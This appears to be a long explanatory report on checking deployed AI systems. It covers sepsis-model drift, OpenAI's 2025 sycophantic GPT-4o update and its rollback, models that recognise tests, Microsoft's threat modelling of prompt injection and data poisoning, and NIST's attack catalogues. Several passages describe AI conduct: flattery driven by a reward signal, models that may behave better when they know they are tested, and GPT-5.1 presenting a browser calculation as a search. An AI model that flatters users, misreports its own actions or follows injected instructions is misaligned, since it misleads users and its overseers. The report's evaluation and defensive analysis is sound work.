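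Scheduled reviews also suit slow drift. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* compares how a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 performed on patients from those years and on patients from 2017 to 2019. It estimates that among 100 of the later patients, 11 of them with sepsis, the model would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than in the earlier period. Few nurses would notice a decline of that size over several years.

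Other changes come with advance notice. The *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that suddenly got worse when the hospital switched to record-keeping software that recorded the same measurements slightly differently. In another example, a change to Medicare's sepsis codes and payment categories led to a 2.8-fold increase in diagnoses of severe sepsis, effectively overnight. A hospital knows the date of a software change or a new billing code, so it can plan to retest its models when either occurs.

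Finlayson and colleagues rely on clinicians as well as technical monitoring to detect changes that nobody planned. They recommend that clinicians speak up when a model's predictions don't match their own judgement, and that the committee make reporting easy and tell whoever reported a problem what came of it. This advice is sensible, since people who never hear back tend to stop reporting, but the letter does not test whether hospitals that follow it catch problems sooner.

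### The second version

The Michigan hospital resumed live alerts from the original model before it moved to a new version in late 2024, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). Neither the 2021 letter nor the study of alert numbers describes any test that the hospital required before turning the alerts back on.

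Epic had released the second version in 2022. Unlike the original, it is built from many small decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it with its own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems that had all made this adjustment. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original, and was higher at every site. The original's results in this study do not show whether it drifted in 2020, because the study defined sepsis differently from the 2021 validation. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis.

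Michigan had the lowest figures on both measures. Its 13% is close to the earlier study's 12%, though the definitions differ and the new version caught a much larger share of cases. The score needed to catch 60% of cases also differed between hospitals, ranging from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or give its staff too many alerts.

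A model already in use is also harder to test. An alert may prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and a culture, and researchers use those same orders to decide who had sepsis, so the model can look more accurate than it is. The researchers found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version came into use, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using the original, four years after the Michigan validation.

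### How many hospitals check their models

Most US hospitals that use predictive AI say they evaluate or monitor it. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed a national survey with a 51% response rate in 2024, and weighted the answers to allow for hospitals that did not reply. It found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI built into their health records. Of these, 79% had evaluated or monitored at least some models after introducing them, and 58% had done so for all or most.

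Another 18% answered "don't know", which leaves only about 3% who said they did no such checks. The survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT, so "don't know" probably means the hospital had no well-established routine. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives a single figure of 58.1% for monitoring. This figure comes from the same survey and matches the share that checked all or most models, so it is not independent confirmation.

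These figures probably overstate how many hospitals review their models continuously. The question covered "evaluation or monitoring", so a hospital that tested a model once after launch could answer yes. The published results do not show how often hospitals checked their models, whether they looked for missed cases, or whether anyone could switch a model off. The 2023 survey did not ask about monitoring, so the results cannot show whether it became more common. But the share of hospitals that tested all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% to 71% in a year.

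Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to test accuracy and bias locally. They are also less likely to use predictive AI, but those that do may have few people to notice when it goes wrong. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 70% of hospitals in the 2025 survey used AI to predict inpatients' risks, the category that includes sepsis. It gives no figure for how many monitored that AI.

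## A ChatGPT update that passed its tests

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the chatbot too agreeable. The new version had mostly passed a review before its release. The problem came from a change to the model itself, whereas the sepsis model in Michigan had stayed the same while its patients changed.

Researchers call the fault sycophancy, a tendency to praise users, agree with them or approve of their actions when an honest answer would not. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. More worryingly, the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding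 on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

### From release to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Staff monitored early usage and user feedback over the weekend. Late on Sunday they changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts, which reduced the problem without retraining. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company published a short explanation on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May.

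OpenAI described the version it restored in the rollback as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the *New York Times*, found that it was sycophantic too. That version dated from late March, and OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose its gains in maths, science and coding. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic.

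Signs of trouble had been appearing since March, when Altman and other executives received puzzling emails from people who felt ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had. OpenAI removed the worst version in under a week, but it did not release a clearly less sycophantic default model until August.

### How the training went wrong

OpenAI adjusts a model's behaviour partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, OpenAI scores them using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

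The weight given to an extra signal can change which answer scores higher. In an invented example, a frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the frank answer wins by 7.4 to 5.8. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer wins by 7 to 6.5.

OpenAI believed something similar had happened. In its view, the new signal and other changes, including those involving memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial separately but together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The fuller diagnosis is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. OpenAI called it an early assessment, and neither account describes an experiment that removed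 the changes one at a time.

### What the review measured

Before release, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of questions about maths, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests focused mostly on harm caused by malicious users. It then ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The users who received the new version liked it, and four employees told the *New York Times* that these users were also more likely to come back each day.

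The A/B test measured an effect of sycophancy, but OpenAI counted it as a success. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier research in which users rated sycophantic responses higher in quality and were more willing to use them again. A larger trial would therefore have given OpenAI more confidence in the wrong conclusion.

The only warning came from people who tried the model by hand, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". According to OpenAI, some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during these checks. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, cite three employees who said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. If the employees are right, the warning was more specific than OpenAI admitted.

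None of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy, so good scores were no evidence that it was absent and did not conflict with the subjective impressions of a few testers. OpenAI nonetheless saw a choice between the two and went with the scores.

Sycophancy was already a well-known risk. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, discouraged it, and the rival developer Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. In the AI RMF's terms, OpenAI had identified the risk under MAP but had no measure for it under MEASURE. The testers' doubts could have filled that gap if OpenAI had given them enough weight to delay a launch.

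### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

OpenAI promised to add a sycophancy test to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B results looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to announce even subtle updates.

The *GPT-5 System Card*, the safety report published with GPT-5 in August 2025, is good evidence that OpenAI introduced the test. It gives GPT-5's main model a sycophancy score of 0.052, against 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early trials with real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common in responses to free users and 75% less common in responses to paying users. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training, so some of the improvement may come from the model learning to satisfy the grader.

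Outside researchers also found improvement. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports on 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another AI model played a user drawn to conspiracies, grand theories or delusions. In the ordinary chat window, GPT-5 showed a third as much harmful behaviour as GPT-4o, weighted by severity, but GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per turn. The sample was small and the graders agreed only moderately, but the results did not depend on the choice of grader.

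Later evidence is less encouraging. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5.3 and three rival models on accounts of personal conflicts from Reddit. Across the study's four measures, 81.6% of ChatGPT's results in the consumer interface counted as sycophantic. The study's definition includes softened criticism, which is sometimes just tact, so this figure can't be compared with OpenAI's scores. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies and found no significant trend over time, so OpenAI's progress between two of its models may not be representative of the industry.

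The promise to block launches is harder to check. The GPT-5 system card gives sycophancy scores but doesn't give a score at which OpenAI would have held the model back. The commercial pressure also remained. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. GPT-4o stayed available in ChatGPT until February 2026. It was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy at that point, according to *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026).

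OpenAI has disclosed more about its updates over time, though not always promptly. It changed ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 to respond better to people in distress, and published safety results more than three weeks later in its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). By August 2026 it was listing changes by date in its *Model Release Notes*, and that month it published safety evaluations for an incremental update to GPT-5.6.

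### How much a clean test can prove

Suppose a company does have a test for the right behaviour and the model never fails it. If every test has the same chance *p* of producing a failure, independently of the others, then the chance that *n* tests all come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large

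The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons, some of whom were claiming operations with no deaths or complications.

After 3,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. At 10 million conversations a day, that allows up to 10,000 failures a day. The true rate may be much lower, but 3,000 tests are too few to establish that. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the company would need 30 million clean tests.

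In this formula, *n* counts only the tests that would have recorded the failure if it had occurred. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so *n* was effectively zero for that behaviour. Running millions more of the existing tests might not have found the fault, but a few dozen suitable ones probably would have, because it was common enough for users to notice at once.

Tests can miss rare failures that will occur when a system is used at a much larger scale. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives the example of a dangerous kind of prompt that would probably not appear among a million test prompts but would appear about a hundred times among ten billion prompts in real use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues offer a partial solution. They estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce the unwanted behaviour, then use the highest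 of these probabilities to forecast what will happen with more prompts. Their forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested. But such forecasts will tend to be too low if real users send a rare type of prompt that the test set lacks.

### Why real use differs from the test

The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use. They rarely are, because testers tend to choose hard or suspicious prompts. After the April update, OpenAI acknowledged that many more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus.

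Researchers also tend to test models through an application programming interface (API), the connection that software developers use, because it is easier to automate than a chat window. Klem and Peters found a sycophancy rate of 63.6% for ChatGPT through the API, 18 percentage points lower than in the chat window. For DeepSeek, the rate was higher through the API. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o also behaved much worse through the API. Because the difference can go in either direction, testers cannot correct for it with a fixed adjustment.

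Models can sometimes recognise a test, too. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues showed transcripts to GPT-5.2 and asked it which were tests. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real conversations. A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would.

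The OpenAI researchers tried to make testing more realistic by replaying past conversations. They removed the old model's last reply, had the new model write another, and counted the bad replies. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of prohibited content changed by a factor of 1.5 or more after release. This method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, while OpenAI's set of deliberately difficult prompts did so in 7. For GPT-5.4, though, the method did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same.

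According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, though that rate would still produce 50 such messages a day out of 10 million. Old conversations also do not show how people will use a new model. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 lists changes in traffic over time as one reason its predicted rates are imperfect.

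### Can monitoring find what testing missed?

One objection to relying on monitoring is that people who didn't think to test for sycophancy may not think to monitor for it either. ChatGPT's history supports this. In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for psychological distress. Usage figures would not have revealed the problem either, because the sycophancy made people come back more often.

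Monitoring can add information that nobody planned to collect. Users did not need a definition of sycophancy to complain that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses, and OpenAI acted within two days of completing the rollout. This is a good argument for the kind of reporting channel that MEASURE 3.3 describes.

User reports also have a weakness, because while people who dislike flattery complain about it, those who are coming to depend on it may be delighted. The emails Altman received from users in March described incredible conversations, and someone had to recognise them as a warning. Reports do little good unless someone who can delay a release takes them seriously. Altman asked colleagues to look into the emails, but OpenAI still released the April update a few weeks later.

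Open-ended review can find problems that users enjoy or never notice. Reviewers or an AI model read a sample of conversations and look for anything unexpected. Williams and colleagues applied an automated version of this review to replayed conversations from before the release of GPT-5.1. It would have found that the model was using a web browser as a calculator while presenting the calculation as a search. Few users would have noticed, because the answer could still be correct.

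This is modest evidence because it covers one fairly common behaviour, found in hindsight. The researchers later forecast how often GPT-5.4 would do the same thing, and their forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Reviewers also have to recognise a problem when they see it. They would probably have spotted the flattery of April 2025 in a few dozen chats, but a user's growing dependence over several weeks would be much harder to see in single replies.

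### When a supplier changes the model

A deployer can often control when its own product changes, even if it has no say in how its supplier tests a model. Developers can usually request a specific dated version of a model instead of the latest one, which is known as pinning. In its API documentation, OpenAI warns that the same instructions may work differently in different versions, and advises developers to pin a version and write their own tests. With a pinned version, the online shop could have run such tests on the new model before any customer used it.

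Pinning only postpones the change, because suppliers eventually retire old versions. OpenAI gives notice so that customers can test the replacement. Microsoft, which sells access to models through its Azure cloud service, lets customers choose to upgrade automatically when a new default version appears, upgrade automatically when the old version expires, or never upgrade automatically. Under the last setting, the product stops working on the retirement date if nobody has acted. An outage is inconvenient but obvious, whereas an automatic upgrade can change a product's behaviour without anyone noticing. For a chatbot that handles personal data, the outage may be the better risk.

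Deployers cannot pin some models to a fixed version. In *Feature Request*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, developers asked for a dated version of GPT-5's chat model because they had no way to keep its behaviour from changing. Kirgis and colleagues compared tests of that model from August and October 2025. Harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour about tenfold in August, and the reverse was true in October. OpenAI's October update may be the reason, since it was meant to improve the kind of conversation tested. The change was an improvement, but a deployer that had tested the model in August would have been relying on results that no longer described it. Such a deployer can send the model the same prompts every day and start a review if the answers change markedly.

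Before switching versions, a deployer can copy OpenAI's replay method on a small scale. The deployer removes personal details from a few hundred past conversations, then runs them through both versions with the product's usual instructions and tools. Staff compare the answers without knowing which version produced which. They should note anything that bothers them as well as the faults on their list. If no address leaks in 300 conversations, the upper bound on the leak rate is still 1 in 100.

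The new version may also be worse. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) measured sycophancy in three generations of Google's Gemini models and found average scores of 1.43, 1.83 and 1.48. The rise in the middle generation was small overall but concentrated in certain models and types of question, so a deployer could have been affected badly or hardly at all, depending on what its customers asked.

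## Threat modelling of AI products at Microsoft

A team can test only for failures it has thought of. At the online shop, nobody had thought of a stranger talking the chatbot into revealing an address, so no test or metric covered it. Threat modelling is a way to find such gaps before testing starts. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, a post from February 2026, adapts the company's long-standing threat modelling method to AI. In separate guidance, Microsoft describes AI threat modelling as "an ongoing engineering mindset rather than a one-time checklist".

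### Where the old assumptions fail

Engineers can usually predict what an ordinary program will do with a given input, but a generative model may answer the same question differently each time. Microsoft notes that models also perform unevenly across languages and cultures. A request that fails in English might succeed in a language that was rare in the training data. The team therefore has to consider a range of likely behaviour, and can't rule out a threat because one attempt failed.

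Well-built conventional software keeps instructions separate from data. If a customer types a database command into the name field of an order form, the software stores it as a name and does not run it. A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any attached documents as a single stream of text, so it can treat text in a document as an instruction. Security researchers call an attack that exploits this prompt injection. The attack is indirect if the hostile text comes from something the model reads, such as a web page or an email, rather than from the user.

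Filters catch many of these attacks but cannot catch them all. In a proof that NIST announced in June 2026, its scientist Apostol Vassilev showed that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt, so prompt injection should stay in the threat model however good the filters become. The proof does not show how hard it is to find the prompts that get past the guardrails, and Vassilev's practical aim is to make finding them take more resources than attackers have.

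System boundaries are also less stable. In a post on its Secure Development Lifecycle, its process for building safe software, Microsoft argues that AI systems collapse trust boundaries by mixing data, tools and agents on one platform. An agent may choose at runtime which tool to call and what to send it, so a data-flow diagram can show the paths open to the agent but not which ones it will take. Microsoft also says that model updates and new tools arrive faster than traditional reviews can handle.

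STRIDE, Microsoft's list of six threat types, still covers some of the threats to AI products. For an email assistant, spoofing includes a message forged to look as if it came from the employee's manager. Tampering includes changes to the model's training data as well as to stored files. Repudiation becomes a problem if the logs don't record whether the employee or the assistant sent a message. Information disclosure might occur if the assistant reveals private mail, and denial of service might occur if a flood of long messages overwhelms it. Elevation of privilege is probably the most useful of the six here, because a stranger who could only send the employee an email may be able to use the assistant to read and forward the employee's messages.

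STRIDE has no obvious category for an employee who acts on a confidently worded but wrong summary, since nobody has attacked anything or gained any permission. Microsoft wants teams to treat overreliance, loss of trust and persuasive errors as seriously as technical failures.

*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a method by Mauri and Damiani that adapts STRIDE by adding assets from data collection, training and deployment to the analysis. The analyst considers how each asset could lose a property such as confidentiality or integrity, and derives threats from the answers. This would help with one of Microsoft's examples, in which an attacker poisons the training data of a log-in system so that it accepts a picture of a raccoon with a monocle. A team that listed only code and passwords as assets could easily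 miss this threat, because the attacker has not touched the code.

### The steps of Microsoft's method

Microsoft now tells teams to begin with the assets they need to protect. For AI systems, these include users' safety, their trust in the system, and the integrity of its instructions and actions, along with the usual private data. Microsoft says teams often under-protect abstract assets such as trust, even though failures to protect them do the most lasting damage. At this stage, the team also decides which actions the system must never take, whatever the benefit.

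The team then maps the system as it operates, which may differ from the design documents. It records how people use the system, which outside data it takes in, which tools it can call and which actions a person must approve. It also traces how the software assembles each prompt from instructions, retrieved documents and memory. Microsoft treats this assembly as a security boundary in its own right, because unexamined assumptions about what to trust build up there.

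Using the map, the team considers who might attack the system, what they would want, and how the system could help them. It also considers how accidents could happen, such as when users overestimate the system, use it for something its designers never intended, or accept errors that the design makes hard to spot. Microsoft advises rethinking any feature that the team can't defend without causing someone unacceptable harm.

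The next step is to rank the threats by severity and use their likelihood to choose the kind of response. Rare but severe failures may need a person to step in, while frequent ones need automatic controls.

Microsoft wants safeguards built into the architecture because it assumes the model will sometimes misinterpret its input. A team can mark outside text as untrusted, give each tool the fewest permissions it needs, require approval for irreversible actions, and check outputs before data leaves the system. Shostack worded his third question to leave room for accepting a risk, so Microsoft is unfair to traditional threat modelling when it says the practice assumes teams can remove risks completely. The difference with AI is that engineers can only limit the damage from a model's tendency to follow stray instructions, whereas they can often fix an ordinary bug for good.

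The team also plans how it will detect and respond to failures. Logs should record prompts and context, and let staff trace an action to the input, tool or agent behind it. Some responses, such as withdrawing access, can be automatic, while others need human judgement. In its guidance, Microsoft considers logging successful if it reveals misuse before users do. The online shop would have failed that standard, because it learned of its fault from a customer's letter. But a company could appear to meet the standard by making it hard for users to complain.

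Microsoft says teams should review all this "often", but neither the post nor the guidance gives an interval or a list of triggers, and none of the suggested measures of success tracks how old a threat model is. Microsoft's advice is more concrete than NIST's on what to examine, but about as vague on when to examine it again. Microsoft admits that its safeguards have drawbacks, including slower systems and extra work for the people who read logs and approve actions, which gives a busy team a reason to postpone the next review.

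### An email assistant in three versions

Suppose a company gives its employees an email assistant built on a supplier's language model. At launch, the assistant only summarises incoming mail. Later it can also send messages, and later still it gains a memory and access to another firm's travel-booking service. The company updates its threat model before each release.

| | Summarises mail | Can also send mail | Also has memory and a booking tool |
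|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | Private mail; accurate summaries | The employee's name and authority; control over what leaves the company | Stored notes about people and projects; travel plans and money |
| Trust boundaries | Incoming mail to the model | Also the model to outside recipients | Also the model to its memory, and the model to the booking service, in both directions |
| Threats | Hostile text distorts a summary; an employee trusts a wrong one | Hostile text causes a leak; the assistant makes a promise the company can't keep | Hostile text enters memory and acts later; the booking service receives too much data or returns hostile text |
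| Safeguards | Mark mail as untrusted; link each summary to the original | Approval for messages to outsiders; limits on attachments and new recipients | Source and expiry date for every note; minimal permissions; approval for purchases |
| Triggers for the next review | A plan to let the assistant act; a new model | A plan to relax approval or add memory or tools; a new model | A change to the booking service; a new source that can write to memory; a new model |

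When the assistant can only summarise email, a hostile message can do harm only through an employee who reads the summary, and she can open the original if something looks odd. Once the assistant can also send email, the same message becomes far more dangerous, even though neither the model nor the attacker has improved.

Approval is then the main safeguard, and it works only if people read what they approve. An employee who sees forty drafts a day will soon start approving them without reading. The company therefore asks for approval only when a message is going outside the company, and has the mail server block certain actions, such as forwarding a whole mailbox, even if the employee approves them.

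Memory makes attacks harder to trace because the harm can come months after the cause. A false note about a supplier might enter the memory in March and affect a reply in May, long after the employee has deleted the original email. The note would seem to be the assistant's own knowledge to an investigator who looked only at the prompt from May. Each note therefore needs a record of its source. The booking service poses a different problem because the firm that runs it can change it without asking the company.

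### How the numbers move

Invented figures can illustrate the jump in risk between the first two versions. In this example, a malicious instruction has a 2% chance of succeeding in any month, whether or not the assistant can send mail. A success costs $1,000 in wasted staff time in the first version but $100,000 in the second, because confidential mail can leave the company.

Summarises only: 0.02 × $1,000 = $20 expected loss a month

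Can also send: 0.02 × $100,000 = $2,000 expected loss a month

Monitoring would probably not reveal the difference, because the chance of a successful attack is 2% a month in either version, which gives the company a 78% chance of getting through a year without one. If it added the sending feature and held its next scheduled review nine months later, it would have taken on almost $18,000 in extra expected loss that nobody had agreed to. Safeguards would reduce the expected loss, but not to its original level. Even if approval stopped nine out of ten attacks, the expected loss would be $200 a month, ten times the original figure.

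Microsoft objects to ranking risks by multiplying impact by likelihood. It argues that this doesn't work for systems used on a massive scale, where even very rare failures can happen every day. This is a good warning against using the likelihood of failure in a single interaction, but the multiplication is sound. An analyst who counts all the interactions in a day will get the right expected number of failures.

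A better reason to put impact first is that estimates of likelihood are often poor. A real team would struggle to defend the 2%, but it could reasonably estimate the cost of a leaked mailbox. If the true chance in the second version were 0.5% or 8%, the expected monthly loss would be $500 or $8,000. Both are far above $20, so the team would reach the same conclusion. However, a team that considers only impact may rate every threat as severe, because people can imagine a disaster for almost any feature. The resulting list gives little guidance on where to start.

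### Catalogues of attacks

Most of the triggers in the table are changes to the product, which the company can anticipate if it talks to its suppliers. New methods of attack are harder to follow. Vassilev reported that a search of one preprint server in July 2024 found more than 11,354 papers on attacks against machine learning since 2021, or roughly nine a day. A company needs somebody else to sort through this research, and three organisations do so and publish catalogues.

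MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, runs ATLAS, a catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques against AI systems. ATLAS draws on real attacks and on demonstrations by red teams and security groups, which gives a team some evidence that a listed technique works. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) links many ATLAS techniques to the security controls that US federal agencies already use, and discusses the residual risk. An assessor can use these links to go from a new technique to the safeguards worth checking. The paper assesses a system's environment, software platform, model and data separately. However, its links were published in April 2025 and MITRE calls ATLAS a "living" resource, so somebody has to add links for later techniques.

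OWASP, a foundation that publishes free guidance on software security, has a shorter list of ten risks for applications built on language models. Prompt injection comes first and disclosure of sensitive information second. Others include poisoned data or models, flaws in third-party components and giving a model too much freedom to act. A small team could check its product against the list in an afternoon, but it could seldom tell from such broad items which part of the system to fix. Microsoft refers teams whose agents use tools to a separate OWASP list of threats to agents.

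NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), is the most systematic of the three. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, its life-cycle stage, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It also gives each attack an identifier. Indirect prompt injection, NISTAML.015, appears under three goals because an attacker can use it to disrupt a system, corrupt its results or extract private data. The taxonomy covers only deliberate attacks, so it excludes an employee's misplaced trust in a summary.

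The 2025 edition, published that March, was the first with an index. It lists 15 numbered attacks on predictive AI and 13 on generative AI, with five appearing in both groups. It has no separate group for attacks on agents, and its section on agent security is less than a page long. The entries for indirect prompt injection and compromising connected resources cover the main threats to an email assistant that sends messages, but a reader would have had to recognise that they applied.

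The November 2026 draft focuses on agents, and NIST has given attacks on them a separate index alongside the general one. This gives the company in the example a reason to review the third version of its assistant even if nothing in the product has changed. NIST is accepting comments until 18 December 2026 and may still change the entries, so a team that cites a number from the draft should note which edition it used.

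The new index came out 20 months after the previous edition, a long wait for a company that relied on NIST alone. A team that wants to stay current would do better to follow ATLAS or the research between editions, and use NIST's numbers to keep its records consistent. If every threat in the company's threat model has a catalogue number and an edition, staff can search for the entries that a new edition affects. For each new attack, they check whether the product has the part the attack depends on, such as a memory or an outside tool. If it does, they add the threat and estimate its likelihood and harm. Staff have to make this comparison themselves because a catalogue doesn't list what the company has connected to its AI model.

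### Evidence that the method finds faults

None of the three Microsoft documents gives a count of faults found or missed, or an example of a product whose threat model the company revised after release. They are good evidence of what Microsoft recommends, but they do not show how closely its own teams follow the advice, who notices when a product has changed, or how long a revision takes. There is little independent research, and the main studies from 2026 test other methods.

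Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite an earlier study by Scandariato and others, which found the threat modelling method STRIDE relatively time-consuming and prone to overlooking threats, even in ordinary software. When Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues searched for methods suited to generative AI, only eight of the 337 papers they found met their criteria.

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues then tried three of these methods on a real product that reads customers' emails and writes market reports. The product had 10 processes, three of which used language models, and 27 data flows. They compared the threats that each method produced with the OWASP list. All three methods identified some threats specific to AI, but their results differed substantially, and they gave limited help with supply chains and human-centred problems. These gaps are serious because the shop's fault came from a supplier's new model,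 and the worst effects of ChatGPT's sycophancy were on people who trusted it.

This is useful evidence about the methods' breadth, and it comes from a setting much like the one they are meant for. It is weaker evidence about whether they find real faults, because a method could match an OWASP category without identifying any actual flaw in the product.

In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem by using two applications deliberately built with security flaws. They compared Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, an older program based on STRIDE, with their own tool, ThreMoLIA, which uses a language model. Both tools received a description and diagrams of each application but not the list of flaws. An expert then judged which flaws each tool's list of threats covered.

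| | Cloud application | Banking application | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known flaws | 7 | 63 | 70 |
| Microsoft's tool | 4 | 35 | 39 (56%) |
| ThreMoLIA, diagrams and descriptions only | 7 | 46 | 53 (76%) |
| ThreMoLIA, best result with extra documents | 7 | 58 | 65 (93%) |

Microsoft's tool missed all ten flaws in the bank's AI customer support, while ThreMoLIA's best runs found every one. Microsoft's tool also found fewer of the other 60 flaws, 39 compared with 55 in ThreMoLIA's best result.

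The 93% overstates ThreMoLIA's advantage. For the banking application, it combines two sets of results, produced with documents that Microsoft's tool never received. The fairer comparison is 76% against 56%, which is still a clear lead. However, the researchers built ThreMoLIA themselves and did not count irrelevant threats against it. Under that scoring, a tool might cover most flaws by producing many vague warnings that are useless to engineers. GPT-5, the language model used, may also have been trained on material about the two applications, although the researchers renamed them to reduce this risk.

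Other results are less favourable to automation. In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026) tested eight language models in 52 configurations on sorting threats to 5G phone networks into the STRIDE types. Larger models generally did better, but the gains were inconsistent and too small to make the models reliable. Sorting threats is a narrower task than finding them, so these results do not directly contradict those for ThreMoLIA. Developers have since released stronger models than GPT-5, and a new test might well produce better scores.

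### Evidence on keeping threat models up to date

Automation could matter more for repeated reviews than for the first one. *Auspex* (2025) describes an AI assistant that, according to its developers, produces threat models in minutes. If that is right, a company could produce a new draft after every update, and its experts could spend their time on what had changed. But they would have to check the draft, since an AI model that gives different answers to the same input may add or drop threats even when the product has not changed. For example, each of the two sets merged in ThreMoLIA covered flaws that the other missed.

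Automated tools also depend on an accurate picture of the system. The original proposal for *ThreMoLIA* (2025) considered no diagrams other than data-flow diagrams for showing the system under review. If an engineer connects the email assistant to the booking service and forgets to update the diagram, the tool will analyse the old version of the product. A company could reduce this risk by generating part of the diagram from the assistant's list of permissions, so that any tool added to the assistant appears automatically.

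Neither Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues nor Adamov and colleagues went back to a system after it had changed, so their studies can't show whether any of these methods keeps a threat model current. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by following a group of products for a year and recording when each new tool, data source or model was added and when the threat model first covered it.

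## NIST's 2026 reports on monitoring and incidents

A threat model stays up to date only if news of changes and failures reaches the people who maintain it. NIST published two reports in 2026 on how organisations get that news. NIST AI 800-4, published in March, covers monitoring AI systems in use, and NIST IR 8621, published by early November, covers AI incidents. Both reports draw heavily on what practitioners said at workshops, so they are better evidence of the difficulties people face than of what works.

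### Three workshops and 87 papers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, held three workshops on monitoring in April and May 2025. One of the first two had 33 experts from federal agencies, and the other had 26 from universities, civil society and industry. The third had 157 participants, including deployers, outside evaluators and academic researchers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) combines notes from these workshops with excerpts from 87 papers. Its attendance figures add up to 216, though it also gives a total of over 250. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme, separating neglected areas from known obstacles and unsettled questions.

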